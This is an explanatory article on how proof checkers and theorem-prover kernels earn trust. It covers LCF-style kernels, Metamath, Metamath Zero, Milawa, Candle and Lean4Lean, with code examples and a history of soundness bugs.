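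The drawback is that the checker has to trust the rules it applies. Wu and colleagues kept the idea of a checker that runs rules, but had it demand a proof of each rule beforehand. Their design has three stages:

1. The recipient fixes the axioms and the definition of "safe".
2. The stranger sends a set of rules, each with a proof that it follows from those axioms and definitions. The checker verifies the proofs and loads the rules. It does this once, however many programs follow.
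3. The stranger sends a program and a hint, called a witness. The checker runs the rules on both and accepts the program if they succeed.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a miniature language in which a program counts as safe if its result is an even number. One program sets x to 4 and y to x + 8, then returns x + y, which is 16. Under the stranger's rules, the sum of two even numbers is even, the sum of two odd numbers is even, and so on. Each rule has a short proof; for two even numbers, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The witness records only that x and y are even. The checker applies the rules line by line, without writing out a full proof that the result is even. If the stranger had included a rule that an even number plus an odd number is even, it would have had no proof, and the checker would have rejected it in the second stage.

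The real system has several hundred rules, supported by about 100,000 lines of definitions and lemmas. All of this is outside the trusted base. The new design added 366 lines to the trusted code, including 282 for an interpreter that runs the rules, bringing the total to just over 3,000. The witness for a real program is still about 15 times as long as the program, counted in symbols, but that is far below 1,000 times.

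The interpreter is small because it does little. It never goes back to try a second rule when the first one fails, so it can miss a proof that a more thorough search would find, but it is still sound. The team designed the rules so that only one ever applies. The checker took 2.19 seconds on a program of 1,816 instructions. A commercial interpreter ran the same rules about five times faster, but using it would have added that interpreter and its compiler to the trusted base.

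### What the criterion leaves out

A second, independently written checker protects against bugs in the first, but not against errors in the input they share. Appel and colleagues checked the same proofs with Twelf and with their own program, but they had only one version of the rules of logic and the theorem statement, which together make up two thirds of their trusted base.

The parser, which turns written text into the data structures the checker works on, is also easy to overlook. It takes up 428 of the 803 lines in Appel and colleagues' checker, more than twice as many as the type-checking. They considered leaving it out and storing the axioms and definitions directly as data. That would have turned 1,865 readable lines into 22,270 entries of bare numbers, and nobody could have confirmed that those entries described a Sparc processor. They decided it was safer to trust a parser than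 a specification no one could read. The proofs, which no one has to read, are supplied as bare numbers and bypass the parser.

Displaying formulas raises the same difficulty in reverse. Many proof assistants let authors define their own notation. If an author defines "<" to mean "less than or equal to", a theorem displayed as x < y may be true only in the weaker sense, and a checker that works on the underlying data will still accept the proof. Pollack therefore asks that every proof language have an official notation, simple enough for people to know exactly which formula a piece of text stands for.

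Paulson imagines a contractor who is paid to deliver a verified operating system and hides a shortcut by tampering with how the formulas are displayed. He considers elaborate defenses against this close to paranoia. He suggests instead writing proofs that people can follow, with the intermediate claims stated explicitly, because an unexpected turn in the argument often reveals a wrong definition.

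## How does the LCF architecture protect theorems without storing proofs?

In the LCF architecture, a theorem is a value of a data type that only the kernel's inference rules can create. If such a value exists, some program must have proved the theorem using those rules, so the proof assistant can discard the steps. The kernel resembles Anderson's reference monitor, with a programming language's type system preventing other code from bypassing it.

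### From Stanford to Edinburgh

Robin Milner built the first LCF at Stanford in 1972. It was named after the "Logic for Computable Functions", which Dana Scott had devised for reasoning about programs. Users stated a goal and split it into smaller goals, and each command added to a proof tree in the computer's memory. According to *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015), this memory was about 1 MB, so large proofs could exhaust it. Users also could not add proof commands, and they had to trust that the built-in ones were correct.

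Milner moved to Edinburgh in 1973 and tackled both problems in a new system, Edinburgh LCF, which appeared in 1975. It carried out the steps of a proof but kept only the result. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the start of a proof to make room for the rest. Milner's team designed a programming language, ML (short for "meta language"), in which users could write their own proof commands but could not create a theorem without proving it. Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) points out that Stanford LCF did not have the LCF architecture, despite its name.

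ML prevents forgery with abstract types. An abstract type hides how a program stores data and lets other code use it only through a fixed set of functions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) gives the example of a dictionary that other code can change only by inserting, updating and deleting entries. A theorem doesn't need a record of past inferences, just as the dictionary doesn't need a record of past insertions.

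### A toy kernel

This kernel, in OCaml, a modern dialect of ML, handles formulas built from named statements and "implies":

```
module Kernel : sig
  type form = Atom of string | Imp of form * form
  type thm
  val assume : form -> thm
  val intro  : form -> thm -> thm
  val mp     : thm -> thm -> thm
  val show   : thm -> form list * form
end = struct
  type form = Atom of string | Imp of form * form
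  type thm  = Thm of form list * form
  let assume a = Thm ([a], a)
  let intro a (Thm (hs, b)) =
    Thm (List.filter (fun h -> h <> a) hs, Imp (a, b))
  let mp (Thm (hs, c)) (Thm (ks, a)) = match c with
    | Imp (x, b) when x = a -> Thm (hs @ ks, b)
    | _ -> failwith "mp"
  let show (Thm (hs, c)) = (hs, c)
end
```

Other code can see only the part between `sig` and `end`, which declares a type `thm` but doesn't show how the kernel stores one. Inside the kernel, a theorem is a list of assumptions and a conclusion. The assumption rule, `assume`, returns the theorem that A follows from A. Implication introduction, `intro`, takes a theorem that concludes B and may assume A, removes A from the assumptions and concludes "A implies B". Modus ponens, `mp`, takes the theorems "A implies B" and A and concludes B. The last function lets other code read a theorem.

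Five calls prove that A implies ((A implies B) implies B). The comments show each result, with assumptions to the left of `|-`:

```
open Kernel
let a = Atom "A"   let b = Atom "B"
let t1 = assume (Imp (a, b))    (* A -> B    |- A -> B             *)
let t2 = assume a               (* A         |- A                  *)
let t3 = mp t1 t2               (* A -> B, A |- B                  *)
let t4 = intro (Imp (a, b)) t3  (* A         |- (A -> B) -> B      *)
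let t5 = intro a t4             (*           |- A -> ((A -> B) -> B) *)
```

The computer can now reclaim the memory that held the first four theorems. The fifth consists of an empty list and one formula.

The logical safety depends entirely on a few comparisons. Anyone can prove "B implies B" with `intro b (assume b)`. If the programmer had left out `when x = a`, `mp` would accept that theorem together with any other and return B, for any statement B.

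### Why a buggy tactic cannot prove anything false

People usually work backward from what they want to prove. A goal, unlike a theorem, is an ordinary pair of assumptions and a formula, so any code can create any goal. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a function, called the validation, that should turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For the goal "A implies B", a correct tactic returns the subgoal B with A as an extra assumption, and its validation applies `intro a`.

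Suppose a programmer writes a tactic with a logical error. To prove A, it looks up the theorem "A implies B" and returns B as the only subgoal, although proving B would not establish A. Its validation applies `mp` to "A implies B" and the user's proof of B. But `mp` requires a proof of A, so it stops with an error. The user loses time, but no false theorem is created.

A validation that builds the theorem directly with `Thm ([], a)` doesn't compile, because the name `Thm` is invisible outside the kernel. One that returns `assume a` produces only the harmless theorem that A follows from A. Milner wrote of this protection that "without it we could not claim to present a viable methodology".

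The user still has to check that the resulting theorem has the same conclusion as the goal and no assumptions beyond those the goal allows. A program that reports success without this check can mislead people even if its kernel is perfect. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes such a case in Lambda Lab, a related teaching tool. A 2026 audit found that four defects together had let Lambda Lab report a false proof of a formula called Peirce's law, because it relied on the tactic code to report success.

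### HOL Light

HOL Light, a proof assistant by John Harrison, follows the same plan with a much richer logic. Its kernel is one file of 671 lines, including comments, in the version distributed as Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012). A theorem is again a hidden pair made up of assumptions and a conclusion, and ten inference rules create new theorems. Most of the rules concern equality, the only logical symbol the kernel starts with. Implication is defined later, and its rules are ordinary functions outside the kernel. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) describes a variant that moves those rules into the kernel and exports its proofs to an independent checker, Dedukti.

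The kernel also has a function, `new_axiom`, that turns any statement into a theorem without proof. Someone could use it, by mistake or deliberately, to make a false statement a theorem. The kernel adds every such statement to a list that anyone can print, so a reader should inspect that list before relying on a result.

The kernel must also check definitions. Gordon recalls that the rules for definitions in early versions of HOL, the system from which HOL Light descends, seemed "obviously correct" until two people independently noticed that they were unsound. The statement "any two members of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type, is true of a type with one member and false of the type whose members are true and false. If a user could define a constant c as this statement, with no mention of α in c's own type, then c would be both true and false, and everything would be provable.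 HOL Light's kernel rejects such definitions.

### What the design adds to the trusted base

The protection depends on the ML compiler's type checker and on the runtime. If the type checker let a program treat a goal as a theorem, the program could bypass the inference rules. The runtime, which manages memory while the program runs, must also leave theorems intact.

Some language features break the barrier by design. OCaml's `Obj.magic` function gives a value any type the programmer chooses. With the toy kernel, `(Obj.magic ([], b) : thm)` is a "theorem" that B holds without assumptions. Older versions of OCaml also let programs overwrite the characters of a string. HOL Light stores the names of constants as strings, so a program could change a name inside a genuine theorem, for instance from `T` (true) to `F` (false). HOL Light's installation notes recommend an OCaml option that makes strings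 unchangeable.

The kernel, the tactics and every library share one running process, so only the language separates them. This matters most when an adversary wrote the tactics. *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (Mulligan, 2023) presents a kernel called Supervisionary that uses operating-system methods instead. It keeps theorems in memory that other programs cannot access, and gives those programs only reference numbers, which they pass back when they request an inference. Tactics can then be written in any language, but the trusted base includes the virtual machine that separates the kernel's memory from that of other programs.

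Making a kernel faster can also make it less trustworthy. Isabelle, another descendant of LCF, runs several threads inside its kernel, which once caused a soundness problem. Its kernel also has no clear boundary, and the code for the theorem type alone is about 2,500 lines long.

Other faults lie outside the kernel. Isabelle users can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and the command that builds a whole project should then reject the project. In the December 2025 release it did not, and a corrected release followed in January (Makarius, 2026, *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*). A project can catch skipped proofs by inspecting its finished theorems. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026), a formal treatment of a cryptographic proof system, includes a script that looks for skipped proofs, hidden assumptions and results accepted without proof. Its documentation also warns that a successful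 build does not verify the ML compiler.

### Paulson's case for LCF

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues that memory is still scarce because proofs have grown as fast as computers. His machine has 32 GB, more than 30,000 times as much as Milner's had. He uses that memory to run six search programs at once alongside Isabelle and to build on very large libraries, rather than to store proofs. He also says that users of Coq, which does keep proof objects, use many tricks to keep them small.

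The LCF architecture also lets anyone add automation by writing a new tactic, which nobody has to review for soundness. But each tactic must reduce its reasoning to the kernel's rules, which takes more programming and can run slowly. When researchers rebuilt the search methods of ACL2, a prover outside the LCF tradition, as a tactic in HOL, the tactic was less general and slower than ACL2. Gordon wrote in 2015 that people had argued for at least 20 years over whether the extra assurance was worth the drawbacks.

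| | LCF architecture | Stored proof objects |
|---|---|---|
| What remains after a proof | The statement and its assumptions | The statement and every step |
| How to recheck it | Run the script again in the same proof assistant | Run any compatible checker on the file |
| What a skeptic must trust | The kernel, ML, and all code in the process that could get around the types | A checker of the skeptic's choice, and whatever runs it |
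| Language for automation | Normally the kernel's own | Any that can write out a proof |
| Result of a bug in a tactic | An error, or a different theorem | The checker rejects the proof |
| Result of a wrong inference rule | False theorems | False theorems |

The second and third rows matter most to a skeptic, and stored proofs are better on both. Peano Lab's developers chose proof objects partly for this reason, and partly because they could damage the proofs on purpose to test whether the checker detected it.

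Paulson's third approach is to make the script itself readable. Neither the LCF kernel nor an independent checker takes any account of the script, and he doubts that either would impress a mathematician who distrusts computers. Isabelle users could prove the toy theorem with a list of commands:

```
apply (rule impI)+
apply (erule mp)
apply assumption
```

Nobody can tell from these lines what they prove. In Isar, Isabelle's structured proof language, the same argument is:

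```
lemma "A --> ((A --> B) --> B)"
proof
  assume a: "A"
  show "(A --> B) --> B"
  proof
    assume ab: "A --> B"
    from ab and a show "B" by (rule mp)
  qed
qed
```

A person can follow a readable proof script without running anything. Paulson wants such scripts in addition to a kernel, and they could hardly replace the kernel in large verification projects. The proofs about seL4 and related software, for example, run to a million lines of Isabelle, which is more than anyone will read.

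### A verified checker for Isabelle's proofs

Isabelle can also record proof objects if a user asks for them. An earlier program checked these by feeding them back through Isabelle's own kernel, so a faulty rule there would have gone unnoticed. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, wrote a separate checker and proved it sound. They first defined Isabelle's underlying logic in about 300 readable lines. Their main theorem is

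check(Θ, P, p) = true ⟹ Θ, hyps(P) ⊢ p.

Here Θ is a theory, which contains the axioms and declared symbols; P is a proof object; p is the claim; and hyps(P) are the assumptions that P uses. If the checker accepts, then p follows from the axioms and those assumptions by the rules in the 300 lines. To understand what acceptance means, a reader can study the definition and ignore the checker's internals.

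Isabelle automatically translates the verified checker into ML, and 150 lines of handwritten, unverified code connect it to Isabelle's data. If those lines mistranslate a proof, no harm is done because the checker must still arrive at a valid proof of the claim, but mistranslating the claim or the axioms could make the result worthless.

The modified Isabelle ran the checker on every named theorem as it went along. It checked all 55,000 lines of the distribution's set theory in 25 minutes. For higher-order logic, which most Isabelle users work in, it checked 10,000 lines, about 12 percent of the main library, in 26 minutes, taking almost six times as long per line. The checker spent much of its time confirming that types and symbols were well formed, and higher-order logic in Isabelle has a far more complicated type system than set theory does.

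Several things remained outside the theorem:

- The code that turns a user's text into formulas could misread a statement before the checker saw it.
- The checker treated definitions as axioms, so it could not detect a definition that made the theory inconsistent.
- The theorem covers one proof at a time. The unverified code had to make sure that two lemmas did not each rely on the other.
- Nipkow and Roßkopf proved the checker correct in Isabelle itself, so a bug in Isabelle could in principle have hidden a bug in the checker.

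A later version covered 29,000 lines of higher-order logic in 110 minutes, including the natural numbers, rings and fields, and cut the time for set theory to 12 minutes. The project's page, TUM's *SW_GruVe*, lists the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection by Isabelle users, as a possible next target. Storage is still an obstacle to checking at that scale. By 2024 Isabelle's source code included a more compact proof format, which Makarius (2024) describes in *Pure/zterm.ML* as mainly for recording proofs. The alternative is to verify the kernel and keep discarding the proofs. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a clone of HOL Light that takes this approach and is verified down to its machine code.

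## How small can a proof checker be, and can it be proved correct?

The smallest proof checkers in regular use are a few hundred lines long, short enough for one person to read closely in a day. Developers who want a more capable checker can instead prove it correct. Another program then has to check that proof, so even a verified checker depends on something that people must inspect.

### Metamath and its single rule

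Norman Megill designed the proof language Metamath in 1990. Its main library, set.mm, builds up mathematics from the axioms of set theory. Every step of a Metamath proof applies one rule, substitution. The verifier takes an earlier statement and replaces each variable with an expression, using the same expression wherever that variable occurs. For example, substituting 5 for a and 3 for b turns a + b = b + a into 5 + 3 = 3 + 5. The verifier needs no built-in logic because it treats "implies" and "for all" like any other symbols, and the library's axioms determine how people can use them.

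Unrestricted substitution would be unsound. One axiom of logic is φ → ∀x φ, meaning that if φ holds, it holds for every x. This is correct if φ does not contain x, as in "2 + 2 = 4". But substituting "x = 0" for φ gives "if x is 0, then everything is 0". Metamath therefore attaches a distinct-variable condition to the axiom. Whenever a proof uses the axiom, the verifier checks that the expressions replacing x and φ have no variable in common. If one contains y and the other z, the theorem being proved must also declare y and z distinct, because someone could later substitute the same variable for both.

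### A proof on a stack

This complete Metamath file proves that if A holds, then "B implies A" holds:

```
$c ( ) -> wff |- $.
$v A B $.
wa  $f wff A $.
wb  $f wff B $.
wi  $a wff ( A -> B ) $.
ax1 $a |- ( A -> ( B -> A ) ) $.
${
  min $e |- A $.
  maj $e |- ( A -> B ) $.
  mp  $a |- B $.
$}
${
  h   $e |- A $.
  a1i $p |- ( B -> A ) $= wa wb wa wi h wa wb ax1 mp $.
$}
```

The first two lines declare the constants and variables. After that, `$f` gives a variable's type (`wff` means "well-formed formula"), `$e` introduces a hypothesis, `$a` an axiom and `$p` a theorem. The symbol `|-` means "is provable". The proof is the list of nine labels after `$=`.

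The verifier reads the labels in order and keeps a stack of statements. For a `$f` or `$e` label, it puts that statement on the stack. For an axiom or an earlier theorem, it removes one entry for each variable and each hypothesis, works out the substitution, and puts the resulting conclusion on the stack. After each label the stack holds:

```
wa    wff A
wb    wff A ; wff B
wa    wff A ; wff B ; wff A
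wi    wff A ; wff ( B -> A )
h     wff A ; wff ( B -> A ) ; |- A
wa    wff A ; wff ( B -> A ) ; |- A ; wff A
wb    wff A ; wff ( B -> A ) ; |- A ; wff A ; wff B
ax1   wff A ; wff ( B -> A ) ; |- A ; |- ( A -> ( B -> A ) )
mp    |- ( B -> A )
```

The last label, `mp`, has two variables and two hypotheses, so it uses all four entries. The two formulas at the bottom fix the substitution: A stays A, and B becomes `( B -> A )`. The hypotheses of `mp` then become `|- A` and `|- ( A -> ( B -> A ) )`, which match the other two entries symbol for symbol. Its conclusion, `|- B`, becomes `|- ( B -> A )`. The stack now holds only the theorem, so the verifier accepts the proof. If the proof had omitted `h`, the stack would have had too few entries for `mp`, and the verifier would have rejected it.

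Because the procedure is simple, many people have programmed it. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, counted 17 verifiers in almost as many programming languages. One of them, mmverify.py, is a few hundred lines of Python. The original program, metamath-exe, checked all of set.mm in about 8 seconds, and the fastest verifier, smm, took 0.93 seconds.

Metamath verifiers are small partly because they leave the library's maintainers to guard against two dangers. One is ambiguous notation, since a verifier compares strings of symbols without parsing them. Suppose a library wrote implications without brackets, and let F stand for "false". Then `ax1` would prove F -> F -> F, which is true if it means F -> (F -> F). But `mp` could treat the same string as (F -> F) -> F. Since F -> F is provable, `mp` would then prove F.

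The other danger is a bad definition, because a verifier treats every definition as an axiom. *Improved definition checking of set.mm, and df-sbc no longer an exception* (Wheeler, 2019) describes a contributor's example of an unsound definition that caused problems. The library's maintainers now also check every change with a verifier called mmj2.

### Metamath Zero

Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to close both gaps and still run fast. It stores formulas as trees, so their structure is unambiguous, and its verifier checks definitions.

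Metamath Zero splits a proof into two files. The specification file is human-readable text that contains the axioms, the theorem statements and the definitions they need, but no proofs. The proof file is binary, and the verifier treats it as if it came from an attacker. The proof file can add its own definitions and lemmas, but no axioms. A specification of Fermat's Last Theorem therefore has to define exponentiation, but not the advanced mathematics used in the proof. In Metamath's set.mm library, leaving out the theorems and their proofs would remove 99.27 percent of the formal text. Theorems in a specification don't refer to one another, so a reader who cares about only one of them can ignore most of the specification.

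The verifier is fast because the proof file specifies every step and never requires building the same formula twice. In Carneiro's version of the theorem above, the proof constructs B → A once, saves it under a number, and reuses it by that number. The verifier can therefore compare two formulas of any length by comparing their addresses in memory. If a proof has length n and the longest theorem statement has length m, checking takes time proportional to mn at worst. Only contrived proofs reach that limit, such as one that repeatedly uses a theorem almost as long as the whole file. For ordinary libraries, the time is proportional to the length of the proofs.

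Carneiro translated set.mm, which has more than 34,000 proofs, into Metamath Zero and verified the result in 195 milliseconds using less than a megabyte of memory. He admits that the comparison with smm's 0.93 seconds favors Metamath Zero, because the translation had already rearranged the proofs to suit the verifier.

The project's main aim is a verifier that checks a proof about its own machine code. The proof would show that if the verifier runs on a specification file and reports success, every theorem in that file is provable. Carneiro chose machine code because a proof about logic gates would hold for only one chip design, and most manufacturers keep their designs secret. Stating the theorem therefore requires a formal description of the processor. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) provides one, and also describes enough of Linux for simple input and output.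 About 25 kinds of instruction are enough for a program like the verifier.

As of 2019, Carneiro had stated the theorem but not proved it. He had specified the logic, the file format and the processor, and had proved about 1,000 preparatory theorems about arithmetic, lists and finite sets. The statement still had a placeholder for the verifier's code, and the compiler meant to produce the code and its proof was only a plan.

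People use Metamath Zero without that proof. For example, Carnap, a platform for teaching logic, checks proofs with a verifier called mm0-zig. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) explains that Carnap's developers cared more about having a verifier "small enough to fit in one person's head" than about speed. They can add a new logic by writing a specification file, without changing any trusted code.

### Milawa's ladder

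A checker that accepts only primitive steps is easy to trust but tedious to write proofs for. Jared Davis's Milawa starts with such a checker and uses it to justify more convenient ones. The project's plan, *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2007), describes a draft of the first checker with about 100 definitions and under 1,000 lines of Lisp. Davis wanted a good programmer or mathematician to be able to review it in a few hours.

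The finished system, in Davis's thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009), has eleven levels. Each level accepts kinds of steps that the one below does not. A level might add a tautology checker, for instance, which confirms in one step a formula that could take Level 1 thousands of steps. Level 11 resembles a simplified version of ACL2, an established automatic prover. The property to prove about each Level n is its fidelity to Level 1:

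if Level n accepts a proof of φ, then a Level 1 proof of φ exists.

Writing out such an argument in Level 1 steps for the most advanced levels would take enormous proofs, so Davis proceeded in stages:

1. He used Level 11, without trusting it, to prove that every level is faithful to Level 1.
2. A program translated the Level 11 proof about each Level n into a proof that Level n − 1 accepts.
3. Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof about Level 3, and so on up to Level 11.

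If Level 11 had a bug that let it accept a false claim about itself, the translated proof would have failed at a lower level. The fidelity theorem guarantees that Level 1 proofs exist, so nobody needs to construct them. This is called reflection: a system proves a procedure correct and then runs it instead of writing out a long proof.

Milawa's ladder of proof checkers still depends on the Lisp system that runs it. Davis proposed running the checker on several Lisp systems, operating systems and processors, because they were unlikely to share a bug. Magnus Myreen later built Jitawa, a Lisp runtime that can run Milawa and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

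### Candle

Candle is a clone of HOL Light that has been verified down to machine code. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem the running program outputs is valid in higher-order logic. In 2006, John Harrison had used HOL Light to verify its own inference rules, but his proof did not cover OCaml or its mutable strings.

Users of Candle write their own tactics, as in HOL Light, so Candle's correctness proof has to hold for any code they write. Candle compiles that code with CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML. Readers of the proof can rely on the compiler's correctness theorem instead of trusting OCaml.

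Anyone who relies on Candle must still trust HOL4, which checked Candle's correctness proof. Carneiro objected in 2019 that Candle could not check the CakeML proof, because it could not handle many of the features that proof uses. The CakeML proof also took about 14 hours to run in HOL4.

### Lean4Lean

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a proof checker for Lean, written in Lean so that Carneiro can prove theorems about it in the same language. The checker was already usable when work on verifying it began. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and is moderately slower than the official C++ kernel.

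Carneiro has proved the main body of the type checker correct. The proof covers the functions that infer an expression's type, simplify it, and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. For instance, if the checker infers a type for an expression, the expression has that type under the formal rules. These results apply to a fixed set of definitions and theorems.

Much is still missing:

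- Carneiro has not verified the function that adds a new definition or theorem, and nobody can use the kernel without it.
- The proof does not cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define numbers, lists and most other data.
- Some steps depend on conjectures, including that an expression's type is unique up to equality by definition. Carneiro had published proofs of these in 2019 but later found an error in one of the lemmas.

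The work has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel. Lean stores a 64-bit summary with each expression so that it can check common properties without searching the expression again. Part of the summary records whether the expression contains variables. If an expression was too deeply nested for the summary, Lean printed an error but continued with a summary of zero, which meant "no variables".

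An attacker could have used this to make Lean confuse universe levels, the numbers that rank types by size and help keep the logic consistent. The function f(ℓ) = max(0, ℓ) leaves every level unchanged, so applying it 2²⁴ times to a variable u still gives u. But that much nesting overflowed the summary, so Lean treated the result as a constant. It would then accept that the results for u and any other level v are equal, and therefore that level 0 equals level 1.

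Carneiro found the bug because he could not prove that the summary was always right. He then worked out how to exploit it. Lean's developers changed the program so that it crashes on such an expression. Lean4Lean's proof still assumes something about the summary that contradicts the summary's definition in Lean, although no run of the program can reach a case where the difference matters. Until someone removes that assumption, readers have to trust that the rest of the proof does not rely on the contradiction.

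Lean4Lean closely follows the official kernel's C++ code, so proofs about it are good evidence about that kernel, but the two may share bugs. According to Lean's Kernel Arena, a public set of tests for such checkers, Lean4Lean is not really an independent implementation. In those tests, it rejected all 97 invalid inputs but also 7 of the 150 valid ones.

### What Gödel's second theorem forbids

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This limits what a logic T can prove about its own checker C, but leaves a useful result within reach. T may well prove the statement

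if C accepts a proof of φ, then φ follows from T's axioms by T's rules.

Metamath Zero aims to prove this claim about a program, and Milawa's fidelity theorems do prove it. T cannot also prove in general that whatever C accepts is true. Suppose C accepts every correct proof, and take φ to be "false". The second claim then means that T contains no proof of "false", which is exactly T's consistency.

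A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but users must then trust the stronger theory. Carneiro's earlier work shows that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory is consistent with the existence of certain very large infinite sets. Candle's developers likewise assume a large enough universe of sets to prove that exported facts are valid, because HOL4 and HOL Light have nearly the same logic.

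Milawa has a rule for concluding φ from a proof that φ is provable. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the rule applies only after someone has proved that a particular φ is provable. It does not add the general statement that everything provable is true.

The theorem also affects whether we can prove that a checker always finishes. For logics like Lean's, a proof of termination usually implies consistency, so Carneiro did not expect to find one in Lean. In fact, Lean's checking procedure can run forever on some inputs. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error if its main functions nest more than 1,000 calls deep, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib.

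A proof that a checker is correct, even one that Gödel's incompleteness theorems permit, is weak evidence if only that checker has checked it. Davis compares this to asking people whether they ever lie. Metamath Zero's theorem would hold even for a verifier that always reported failure, so users also have to see the verifier accept something useful.

### Trusted lines by checker

These counts measure different things, so the last column lists some of what each one omits.

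| Checker | Lines to trust | What the count omits |
|---|---|---|
| mmverify.py, for Metamath | a few hundred | Python, and the library's notation and definitions |
| Verified checker for Isabelle's proofs | about 450: 300 of definitions and 150 of connecting code | Isabelle, which checked the proof about it, and ML |
| HOL Light's kernel | 676 (671 in the 2012 version) | OCaml's compiler and runtime |
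| Milawa, Level 1 | under 1,000 in the 2007 draft | The Lisp system |
| Proof-carrying-code checker | about 2,700, including the axioms and the processor description | The C compiler |
| nanoda, for Lean | under 5,000 | The Rust compiler and libraries |

### Does a lower line count mean fewer bugs?

pqnelson tries to calculate how short a kernel must be to count as a candidate for "bug free". Assuming 20 bugs per 1,000 lines, the answer is 441 lines. But at that rate a program of 441 lines would contain nearly nine bugs on average. The calculation shows only that zero bugs lies within three standard deviations of the average. If each line independently has a 2 percent chance of containing a bug, the chance that all 441 are correct is 0.98⁴⁴¹, or about 1 in 7,400. Even a 50 percent chance would require a program of no more than 34 lines. Either no useful kernel is likely to be free of bugs,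 or a rate for ordinary code says little about short programs that experts have studied for years.

Metamath shows that a simple design does not guarantee a correct proof checker. *A curious bug in metamath-exe verification* (House, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a 224-byte file made metamath-exe accept a proof of an arbitrary statement. The compressed proof format refers to earlier steps by number, and the program did not check whether a number was too large for the computer's integers. In House's example, the proof ended by citing the theorem it was supposed to prove. The much shorter mmverify.py is immune because Python integers do not overflow.

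But mmverify.py has had bugs too. Orendorff (2007), in *mmverify.py bug*, found a file that mmverify.py accepted and metamath-exe rejected. In 2022 another user noticed in the same thread that mmverify.py let an axiom use a variable with no declared type, though any theorem relying on that axiom would still have caused an error. Short programs are easier to review, but that doesn't ensure that anyone reviews them, and these bugs may have survived because few people use the verifiers and even fewer study their code.

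Lean's history suggests that added features matter too. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 extended that kernel, largely for speed, with fast arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for more complicated data types, and soundness bugs followed. Lean (2026) reports in its August release notes that the smaller nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel.

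Counts of known bugs also depend on how hard people look. The same release notes credit OpenAI's internal models with finding another kernel bug, so part of the recent increase may reflect better searching rather than worse code.

Every count leaves out some of the code that a checker relies on. The August release also fixed an overflow in Lean's runtime that could corrupt memory and lead to a proof of "false" on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large numbers, could produce wrong results in rare cases. Neither fault was in the kernel's source code. Lean4Lean uses the same runtime, so a complete proof about its source code would not have ruled out the memory fault.

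## What does a small kernel cost in checking speed?

A kernel with only a few simple rules is slow at checking long calculations, because each rule covers a tiny step and the kernel has to check every step. Some proofs would need billions of steps. Developers therefore add features that let the kernel calculate faster, but most of these features enlarge the trusted base.

### Proving that 1,000,003 is prime

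If 1,000,003 had a divisor other than 1 and itself, it would have one no larger than its square root, which is just over 1,000. So to prove that it is prime, it is enough to show that none of the 999 numbers from 2 to 1,000 divides it.

The simplest logics represent numbers in unary. The number 3 is "the successor of the successor of the successor of zero", and 1,000,003 is a string of more than a million symbols. To show that 7 does not divide it, a proof removes seven symbols at a time, 142,857 times, until four are left. That takes about a million steps, so checking all 999 divisors takes about a billion.

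A library can instead define binary digits inside the logic and prove rules for calculating with them, as HOL Light's library does. In binary, 1,000,003 has 20 digits, so a long division takes perhaps 200 steps and the whole proof takes about 200,000. This adds nothing to the trusted base, because the kernel stays the same.

Lean's kernel has built-in arithmetic. It stores whole numbers in the computer's own format and passes large ones to the GMP library, so testing each divisor takes one operation. This adds GMP to the trusted base, along with the assumption that the fast answers always match the definitions in the logic. For example, Lean defines the remainder of 5 divided by 0 as 5. If the kernel's fast arithmetic returned 0 instead, Lean could prove that 5 equals 0, and from that any statement.

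With fast arithmetic, a short proof can also trigger an enormous calculation. The expression 2^(2^40) takes a few characters to write, but its value takes up about 137 gigabytes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the kernel no longer computes numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit.

### Reflection

Built-in arithmetic speeds up each division, but a proof that lists all 999 of them is still long. Reflection, the method behind Milawa's higher levels, shortens the proof itself. Here the user proves the correctness of a program that tests for divisors:

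```
def noDivisor (n : Nat) : Nat → Bool
  | 0     => true
  | m + 1 => n % (m + 2) != 0 && noDivisor n m

theorem sound (n m : Nat) (h1 : 1 < n)
    (h2 : n < (m + 2) * (m + 2))
    (h3 : noDivisor n m = true) : Prime n
```

The function tries every divisor from m + 1 down to 2, and `%` gives the remainder. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, the user applies `sound` with n = 1,000,003 and m = 999. The kernel confirms that `noDivisor 1000003 999` equals `true` by running the function. The proof is one line, and a proof for another prime would be just as short.

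Reflection adds nothing to the trusted base in Lean or Rocq, because their kernels already evaluate functions when they compare types. But it gives the kernel much more to evaluate. Checking that the smallest 15-digit prime is prime would take about ten million rounds of this loop.

Rocq has two faster ways to evaluate functions. Its virtual machine translates a function into bytecode, simple instructions that a C program interprets. Its native compilation translates the function into OCaml and then into machine code. The virtual machine adds the bytecode translator and the interpreter to the trusted base, while native compilation adds OCaml's compiler. The Rocq developers' list of critical bugs includes one in which the virtual machine could confuse the cases of a data type that had more than 256 of them, which made it possible to prove a false statement.

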